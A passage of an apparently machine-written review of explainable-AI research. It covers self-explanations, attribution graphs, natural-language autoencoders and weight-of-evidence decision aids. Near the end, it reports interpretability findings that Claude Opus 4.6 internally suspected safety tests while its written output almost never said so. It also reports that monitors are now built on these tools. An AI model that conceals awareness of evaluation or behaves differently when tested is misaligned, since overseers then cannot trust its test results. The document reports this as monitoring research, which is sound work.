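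Part of that shared benefit may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a different answer too often. In cases where the model's answer had stayed the same, they predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Any text that argues for the original answer might have this effect, even if its reasons are irrelevant.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. But the replacement explanations were other models' accounts of their own answers, and two models can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the short time in the job, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior position, age and education.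 An outsider who had studied GPT-5.2's other predictions might also have mentioned the short time in the job.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a test closer to this. They trained two models on the same records of how one of them behaved, then asked both whether particular changes to a prompt would alter that behaviour. The model predicting its own behaviour did no better than the other. These models gave yes-or-no predictions, not written explanations, so the two results don't directly conflict.

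In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, much of the benefit also carried over between models. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage, and the predictor had to give the model's answer to the second question. Chains of thought from a Llama model raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting two other models' answers.

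One of the paper's examples suggests why. The second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the predictor first guessed 1890. It correctly changed its guess to "no answer" after seeing the chain of thought for the first question, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor may have corrected its guess using what it learned about the passage, without learning anything about the model.

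### People, weak judges and strong judges

Language models seem to benefit from explanations much more than people do, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 students predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions, and the rest were "pragmatic" edits, which change what a question assumes or implies. An edit might replace "all" with "some", swap in a related word, add a relevant fact or change an assumption.

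The students' accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. With at most 700 predictions in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. It could also be due to practice, since the students always saw the explanations in the second half. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the students had to answer every question. In one typical condition, the weaker judge's results were:

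| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it attempted | 44.2% | 77.2% |
| Correct among those attempted | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| Correct overall | 35.8% | 65.9% |

If the judge had attempted 77.2% of the questions at its original accuracy, it would have scored 62.4%. About 27 of the 30 points therefore came from attempting more questions, and only about 3 from answering more accurately. The judges were also poor substitutes for the students, matching the students' predictions only about 60% of the time.

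The students' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that clearly applied to the new question. For example, an explanation that mentioned free lunches for eligible pupils helped with a question about who is guaranteed lunch at school. Explanations misled students when a vivid detail seemed relevant but wasn't. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one student wrongly inferred what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

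Explanations generally help stronger predictors less. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% when Qwen3-32B was the predictor, but only from 79.4% to 84.2% for the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash. The difference remains after normalising, with an NSG of 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Explanations can make strong predictors worse. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

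The researchers trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations from such investigations. Five other models then predicted whether particular edits would change the Qwen models' behaviour. Before training, the Qwen models' explanations helped none of the five. After training, they helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest. The strong predictors could already work out a lot from the conversation alone, and the trained explanations distracted them from it with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

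The training did help the larger model in a separate test, where prompts contained a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". An explanation counted as correct if it attributed the answer to the hint only when the hint had changed the answer. Training raised the accuracy of the larger model's explanations from 59% to 68% but did not improve the smaller model's.

### When the predictor doesn't need the explanation

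In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) question whether language models should judge explanations at all. They had language models predict how text classifiers would categorize texts such as film reviews and biographies. Half the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true category would score 50%.

On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70%. To do this, they had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its decisions. Presumably, the texts that confused the classifier also confused the predictors. Adding explanations usually changed the scores only slightly. The explanations may have contained little information, or the predictors may have ignored them, and the scores don't show which.

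One remedy is to replace the category names with labels, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0" and the predictor has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a dummy explanation that only gave the name behind each label. It scored higher than all the real concept-based explanations, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

These experiments used predictors of at most 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, and the written rationales came from a separate model, so they don't directly test self-explanations. NSG avoids part of the problem by subtracting the predictor's performance without the explanation. But an explanation can still raise the score by adding information about the task, as the dummy explanation did. Poché and colleagues recommend including dummy explanations as a control, using several predictors, and choosing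 tasks that the predictors can't solve from general knowledge.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies of self-explanations gave their predictors different problems:

| Study | What the model did | How the input changed | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | judged records with a few named features | usually one or two features | NSG of 11% to 37% |
| Hong and Roth | answered general-knowledge questions | an edited or newly written question | +2 points for people, about +15 and +30 for model judges |
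| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | answered questions about a passage | another question about the same passage | +18 to +24 points for chains of thought, +3 to +4 for post-hoc explanations |
| Karvonen and colleagues | behaved oddly with real prompts | an edit to the prompt | no help before training, mixed results after |

A patient's record has only a few features, and the altered record changes one or two of them, so an explanation that discusses the main features will often cover what changed. In the odd cases, the cause might be a variable's name or the order of a list, and the model has to pick it out from everything in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the tasks may account for the difference. Their system searched for unexpected behaviour, where a model's usual reasons are least likely to apply.

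The studies' results also differ on whether a chain of thought is more useful than a post-hoc explanation. The chain of thought was far more useful for questions about passages, but no more useful in Hong and Roth's study. When Qwen 3 models judged records, the explanation shown to the user gave a higher NSG than the raw chain of thought. A chain of thought about a passage may quote evidence that also answers the next question. When the input is a record, the predictor can already see every feature, and the important ones are easier to find in a 135-word explanation, the average length in that study, than in a 722-word chain of thought.

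*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence from the passage raised exact matches by 10 to 17 points, more than post-hoc explanations did. Quoting only the most influential word made almost no difference. When a language model rewrote the attributions in more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points, which suggests that useful content mattered more than good writing.

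### Turning attributions into a story

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, nevertheless argue that explanations should be narratives, because people understand connected events better than lists. They identify four properties of a narrative: a continuous structure, causes and effects, fluent language and varied vocabulary. They also propose seven automatic measures of these properties. One of them, the continuous structure rate, tests whether the order of the sentences matters:

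CSR = (perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) / perplexity in order

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If shuffling a story's sentences raises its perplexity from 20 to 26, its score is the proportional increase, 0.3. Shuffling a list of factors might raise its perplexity from 20 to only 21, for a score of 0.05.

A narrative can gain continuity by adding things that aren't in the model. Cedro and Martens give an example of a good narrative, based on a loan application and its SHAP values. The amount requested counted against the applicant, while age, renting, the purpose of the loan and sex counted in favour. In the narrative, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount", age then pulls the assessment back, and renting builds "on that shift". SHAP values have no such sequence, because they average over every order in which the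 features could be revealed. A reader might infer, with no support from these values, that age mattered only because the amount had raised a concern, and so would matter less for a smaller loan.

Another of the seven measures, the cause-effect-adjusted context progression rate, is meant to measure causal links. Any such measure can show only that a text presents something as a cause, so a false story could score as well as a true one. Cedro and Martens draw on the principle that a story explains an event only if it includes things causally relevant to it. Checking whether a story does so requires experiments on the model.

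### Deference to fluent reasoning

Lack and colleagues worry that displayed reasoning encourages people to hand their judgement over to the AI. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system seem like a mind that deliberates, which is something people can defer to. They don't claim that a chain of thought necessarily increases deference, because people also have to believe the system knows better than they do. Decades of publicity about machines outperforming experts have encouraged that belief.

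They contrast chatbots with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. Its owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction by seeing whether the machine finishes on time. Someone who reads a chatbot's reasons rarely finds out whether they were true, so experience does little to correct misplaced trust.

The argument is mostly conceptual. It fits the finding that the students in Hong and Roth's study became much more confident in their predictions about GPT-4 with explanations, but hardly more accurate. However, those students weren't deciding whether to accept GPT-4's answers. A direct test would compare how often people accept wrong answers with and without the displayed reasoning.

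Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models for their reasons. That seems too strong. Even if the refused applicant's letter is wrong about how the model reached its decision, it can help her spot the outdated debt figure.

### The five questions

1. **Concepts.** A written explanation can use any concept its reader knows, including ones that aren't in the input, such as "risky". The model may not have used the same concept to reach its answer.

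2. **Links.** Ordinary language can express causes, conditions, exceptions and alternatives, so it can state every link in the lender's rule. It can also suggest links that don't exist, especially when a writer turns a list of factors into a story.

3. **Inference.** Readers do best when the explanation states a criterion that plainly covers the new case. On average, though, the students in Hong and Roth's study gained only 2 points.

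4. **Faithfulness.** The format doesn't guarantee any. Self-explanations do help to predict how models judge simple records, but most of that help is also available from other models' explanations. For unusual behaviour, they can omit the real cause or get it wrong.

5. **Effort.** A paragraph is easy to read, and that ease can hide how little it establishes. A chatbot user can check a stated reason by changing the prompt and asking again, several times if the answers vary. A loan applicant usually can't.

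## Graphs of a language model's internal steps

The reason a language model gives for an answer can have nothing to do with how it reached that answer. An attribution graph is based on the model's computation instead. Each box stands for a concept that was active inside the model as it processed a prompt, and each arrow shows how much one concept contributed to another or to the output.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the method, developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

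### From neurons to boxes and arrows

The obvious units for such a graph are the model's neurons, but many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore draw the graph from a substitute:

1. **Build a replacement model.** They train a second network to reproduce the output of the original's neurons, using units that are easier to interpret. They call these units features, which here means patterns inside the model and not inputs such as debt. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active on average at each token (a word or part of a word).

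2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The replacement makes mistakes, so the researchers measure the gap between the two models on the prompt and add it back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.

3. **Measure direct influence.** The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight between them on this prompt. The arrows into t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

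4. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software keeps the parts with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the boxes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

5. **Label.** People read passages of text that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "Texas".

6. **Group.** A pruned graph can still have hundreds of boxes, so people merge those that play the same role. In a prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. All that mattered was that the word starts with D, so the three became one box.

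Suppose a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 1 and arrows coming in from two other features. A "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, and a "state" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.3 contributes 0.6. The total of 2.6 activates "Texas". Without "Dallas", the total would be 0.6 and "Texas" would stay off. SHAP values have no such links between concepts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

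Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku outputs "Austin". It might work out the state first, or it might have picked up the pairing of Dallas with Austin from similar sentences in its training data. In simplified form, Lindsey and colleagues' graph looks like this:

```
Dallas ───> Texas ───────────┐
                             ├──> say Austin
capital ──> say a capital ───┘
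```

Features labeled "Say Austin" make the model more likely to output "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut that runs alongside the route through the "Texas" features.

A reader can infer more than the graph shows. If the model uses Texas to find the capital, then replacing Texas with another state inside the model should produce that state's capital, even though the prompt still names Dallas. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues found the features for California by running a similar prompt about Oakland. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento".

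They also suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The researchers had chosen their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

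### Why matching the output isn't enough

On the Dallas prompt, the corrected replacement model must give the same output as the original, because the error nodes add back every difference between the two. The matching output is therefore not evidence that the original model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

Changing the prompt, as in counterfactual simulation, doesn't settle the matter either. A model that had memorised a capital for each city would also answer correctly about Oakland. The two possibilities come apart only when researchers change the intermediate step:

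| Test | Expected if the model uses the state | Expected if it memorised city–capital pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the Dallas prompt | Austin | Austin |
| Change "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Keep "Dallas" but swap Texas for California inside the model | Sacramento | Austin |

The particular answer matters too, because careless tampering could easily stop a model from outputting "Austin" but would be unlikely to make it output the capital of the state the researchers had put in.

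The swap doesn't measure how much Texas and the shortcut each contribute to the normal answer. Lindsey and colleagues pushed the suppressed features to negative values, well outside their usual range, and some swaps needed a stronger push, notably when the substitute wasn't a US state. Their intervention method also guarantees some of the predicted effects of one feature on another, so they give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

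People can draw wrong inferences from a graph, as an arithmetic example shows. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while another estimates the size of the sum. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the estimate and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would give. The tests support the two paths, but not the rule that Haiku adds the remaining digit to itself when the other is suppressed.

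### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model without the correction for a particular prompt. It chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest tokens and those the original got wrong. The reconstruction error, averaged across layers, was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. On an unusual prompt, the errors can hide almost all of the model's internal steps. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the boxes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

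Copying the attention patterns also means that the graph doesn't show why information moved where it did. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced Haiku's answer to features active at option B, but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

The graphs also normally omit features that other features have switched off. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku invented an answer about someone, a reader would need to know what kept those features off, but the graph may lack that "rules out" link.

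Labels can mislead even when the arrows are right. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A reader with the wrong label would expect the feature to be active for 37 + 58, whose last digits are 7 and 8. Few concepts allow such a thorough check, and the researchers expect worse labeling problems for concepts like refusal, which has many subtly different forms.

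A reader can put more trust in a prediction about the next step than in one about a distant consequence. If researchers change a feature in both the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects are fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grow with each layer after that.

### Who can reason with a graph?

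Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt took a few hours of human effort, even if the prompt had only tens of words. Simplifying the graph saves effort but hides more of the computation. For one acronym prompt, pruning the graph from 236 boxes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important boxes comes from features that remain in the graph rather than from error nodes or deleted boxes.

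Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making graphs of models whose weights are public. Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Anyone can now produce a graph, but reading one still takes knowledge of the method and its faults. If the lender used a language model, an auditor might look for a path from the applicant's postcode to "refuse" and test it by suppressing the postcode features. The applicant would need the auditor's conclusion in a sentence or two.

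Ameisen and colleagues used language models to score how interpretable the features were, and left readers to judge whether the groups of features made sense. These checks don't measure how well people reason with a graph. Researchers could test this directly by having people predict the results of interventions they hadn't seen, with and without the graph. They would need the people without the graph for comparison, because anyone who knows the state capitals might guess "Sacramento" from a description of the swap. The arithmetic case would be harder to guess, since few people would expect the model to estimate the sum and work out its last digit separately.

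### Active concepts and beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, the study of which concepts are active in an AI system, from propositional interpretability, the study of the system's attitudes to whole propositions. Examples of such attitudes are believing that Dallas is in Texas and wanting a user to be safe.

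A list of active concepts does not show what attitude the model takes toward them. "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" could all be active while a model processes "Dallas is the capital of Texas", a denial of that sentence, or a story whose narrator lies about it. An active "deception" feature might mean that a model is about to deceive someone or that it is reading a spy novel. Concept activation vectors, the directions that stand for ideas such as "spout", have the same limitation.

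Arrows and interventions bring these graphs closer to explanations in terms of beliefs and aims. The California swap shows the model using a connection between a state and its capital to reach an answer, which is part of what people mean when they attribute a belief. Lindsey and colleagues also found something like an aim. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Steering these features changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. This is good evidence that "rabbit" was a target for the line, though the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

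The graph does not label aims or beliefs. Researchers inferred the plan from when the features were active and what happened when they changed those features. Chalmers proposes a much more ambitious goal, "thought logging", meaning a record of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

### Reading the neurons after all

Replacement models would be less necessary if people could understand the original neurons. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that they mostly can. A famous neuron in an image classifier seemed to respond to two unrelated things, cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. This label also helps people predict what the neuron will respond to. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

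Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether to include weak activations.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A fairer comparison may use Cammarata's recent sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, about 70% of which had one main meaning, though the tools had also changed. Ameisen and colleagues provide contrary evidence, since their replacement features scored well above raw neurons on their automated measures of interpretability.

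Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, warns in the Hindustan Times article that understanding part of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron might do something quite different in combination with another. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons act together. But if the labels hold up, researchers could draw the arrows between parts of the real model and avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces.

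### Turning internal activity into text

Other recent tools leave out most of the graph to make the result easier to read. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. On the Dallas prompt, a tool like this might list "Texas", but the list doesn't show whether the model used "Texas" to reach "Austin".

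Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate the activity into paragraphs. One language model receives the activations from a single layer at one token and writes a description. A second language model receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both for reducing the difference. The score is

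FVE = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object to treating this score as a measure of explanation because it does not require the text to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain false details. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might wrongly state that the passage mentions a particular king. They recommend looking for themes, and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

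The researchers also test descriptions by intervention. For the carrot poem, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a description that repeatedly mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model in the direction of the difference between them. The intervention worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This supports the claim about the planned rhyme but doesn't verify every sentence in the description.

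Even an unreliable description can start a useful line of reasoning. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Following this lead, the researchers found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. The intended reader may also be another AI. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents were better at finding the source of the misalignment when they had the descriptions.

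A description can express an attitude, which a list of concepts can't. Some descriptions of Opus 4.6 indicated that it suspected a safety test when its written output didn't mention one. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions showed this suspicion more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's own text almost never showed it in most of them. Because nobody can observe the belief directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure behaved as it should. The descriptions showed suspicion more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the tests were rewritten to be more realistic. These results are reasonable evidence that the descriptions detect something about being tested, but it is harder to show that they detect a belief.

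Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda, et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that solve particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. Fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved hard, but translating its activity into text works well enough that Anthropic has built working monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. The work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its chain of thought may reveal less.

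Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post about the translation method, notes that attribution graphs are hard to read without further work. The method's paragraphs are easier to read, but each describes a single moment at a single layer, so a reader still needs something like the graph to see how one step led to the next.

### The five questions

1. **Concepts.** The features come from a substitute trained on the model's activity, and people supply the names. "Texas" is easy to recognise and reuse. Other features are too narrow: across 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no single feature for "say 'during'" was active in all of them.

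2. **Links.** Arrows show the direction and strength of influence for one prompt. They leave out how attention chose what to combine, and usually what kept an inactive feature off. Text translations can mention links, but their training doesn't check them.

3. **Inference.** A reader can predict what will happen if researchers change an intermediate step, and researchers can run the experiment. The prediction about California succeeded, while the one about a missing 9 was off by one.

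4. **Faithfulness.** The graph describes a replacement model, so each important path needs a test on the original. A successful intervention is much better evidence than a matching output, although it may not show how much the path normally contributes.

5. **Effort.** The finished Dallas diagram takes seconds to read. Producing and checking such a diagram takes an expert hours, and most prompts don't yield one.

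## Evidence for and against the user's own hypotheses

A loan officer reviewing the refused application has to decide whether the applicant will repay. She could read the lender's rule, trace the steps inside a network or ask a language model for its reasons, but each would tell her something about why the system refused.

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that AI systems should help with that question directly. Under this proposal, called evaluative AI, the officer picks a hypothesis, such as "she will repay", and the system lists the evidence for and against it instead of recommending an answer and defending it. The officer can then ask for the same on "she will default" and compare the two.

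### Why stop recommending?

Miller starts by noting that people often accept wrong recommendations, and often ignore right ones because they don't trust the system. Explanations were meant to fix both problems, but in many experiments people paid little attention to them, and sometimes explanations made over-reliance worse.

Miller thinks this is because the explanations address the wrong question. A doctor looking at a skin lesion wants to explain the lesion, but a system that outputs "melanoma" gives her something else to explain, its own output. It then typically lists evidence for melanoma and against the alternatives. To catch a mistake, she would need evidence against melanoma and for another diagnosis.

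Miller also draws on research showing that experts tend to reach a likely hypothesis by intuition and then test it. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An AI recommendation pre-empts the user's own initial hypothesis and gives little help with testing one.

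Miller's prototype for skin lesions covers seven diagnoses and highlights the three most plausible. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then select melanoma and see the evidence for and against that.

Miller intends this approach for important decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. Still, Miller hopes people will engage more with a system that follows their own way of thinking and leaves them in control.

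### Weight of evidence

To build such a system, developers need a measure of how strongly a finding supports a hypothesis. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted one called weight of evidence, which goes back to Peirce. For a hypothesis h, an alternative h′ and a finding e, it is

woe = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

The numerator is the probability of the finding if h is true, and the denominator is its probability if h′ is true. A positive weight supports h and a negative one supports h′. With base-2 logarithms, a weight of +1 doubles the odds of h and −1 halves them.

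Suppose the lender's records of past borrowers show the following:

| Finding | Among those who repaid | Among those who defaulted | Ratio | Weight for "will repay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 60% | 30% | 2 | +1 |
| High debt | 20% | 80% | 1/4 | −2 |
| Both | | | 1/2 | −1 |

The two findings together halve the odds that the applicant will repay. If eight borrowers repay for every one who defaults, the odds start at 8 to 1 and fall to 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of repayment. The evidence counts against her, but she will probably still repay.

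An officer who looked only at the weights could easily miss this. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues see an advantage in separating evidence from starting odds, because people often neglect base rates when a single probability combines the two. But they interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who had used their tool, and some of them struggled with the idea of a prior probability.

Adding the weights also assumes that income and debt are unrelated both among people who repaid and among people who defaulted. If they are related, the system should measure the weight of debt among high earners only. Suppose 30% of the high earners who repaid had high debts, compared with 60% of the high earners who defaulted. The weight of the applicant's debt is then −1 instead of −2, so the weights add up to zero and her odds stay at 8 to 1.

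### Estimating house prices

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 American houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and fireplaces, along with weights of evidence from a simple classifier. The researchers chose the houses so that the classifier was right about six and wrong about six.

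One group saw the classifier's answer and the evidence for and against it. Another saw only that evidence. The evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but not the classifier's answer.

| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the classifier when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
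| Disagreed when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average of (c − a)², where c is a person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and a is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if wrong. The evaluative group scored significantly better than the other two groups and took no longer. Compared with people who saw a recommendation, its members agreed with about 1.2 fewer of the six wrong answers but also rejected about 0.4 more of the six right ones.

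That tradeoff is worthwhile when the classifier is wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a classifier that was right more than about three-quarters of the time, the extra rejections of right answers would outnumber the mistakes avoided. The Brier score also improved only slightly. Someone who put 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, better than any of the groups.

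In a follow-up, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for all three prices used it more than the other groups, who often relied on the facts about the house. This group also noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one expensive house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high", and everyone who saw this chose "medium". Hiding the classifier's answer therefore does little to protect people from its mistakes when the evidence clearly favors that answer.

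### Two tests with less favourable results

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that people who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than people who got recommendations or had no AI. The 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, and the simulated AI help was 70% accurate. The evidence-only group was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

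Recommendations did lower the amount of evidence people needed before accepting a theme, most of all when they came with explanations. Evidence alone left this threshold about where it was without AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. However, people without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme, with a threshold of about 1.16 where 0 is neutral, so recommendations moved people closer to neutral. The shift matters most where a false positive does more harm than a miss, as when an investigator identifies a suspect.

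A study of emergency medicine gives some support for having AI make recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim et al., 2025), 35 clinicians decided whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. When AI gave them a summary of the patient's condition and a recommendation, their odds of deciding correctly were 1.8 times those without AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone made no significant difference.

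This isn't a direct test of evaluative AI. The summary flagged abnormal findings but didn't weigh them for and against a hypothesis, and Miller's approach takes time, which is scarce in emergencies. The difference between the two displays was also not significant, and in about a third of decisions the clinician had moved on before the recommendation appeared.

### Nine infants

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team expected clinicians to want technical explanations of the model. When the team asked, the clinicians couldn't say what they wanted, so the team showed them predictions without explanations and watched how they reacted.

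For the second infant, the system gave a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One asked to see what the model had detected, to check whether they and the model were "thinking alike". The team had also watched three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same sign. The developers therefore drew a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of the video.

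Clinicians used the graph to return to the stretches of video with the highest risk. In the third infant's video they found a clenched fist, which they judged harmless without other signs. For the eighth infant, the prediction was 76%, but the clinicians had concluded that the risk was low. One of them wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to keep a closer watch.

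Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as evaluative AI, although the system gave an answer and no evidence against it. The graph is closer to a heat map over time. It worked, where many heat maps fail, because the clinicians could already name and judge what they found in the highlighted stretch. The study shows that experts will use such a tool to question their own judgement. It can't show that the clinicians' decisions improved, because it had nine infants and no later diagnoses, and the clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

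### Who should form the hypotheses?

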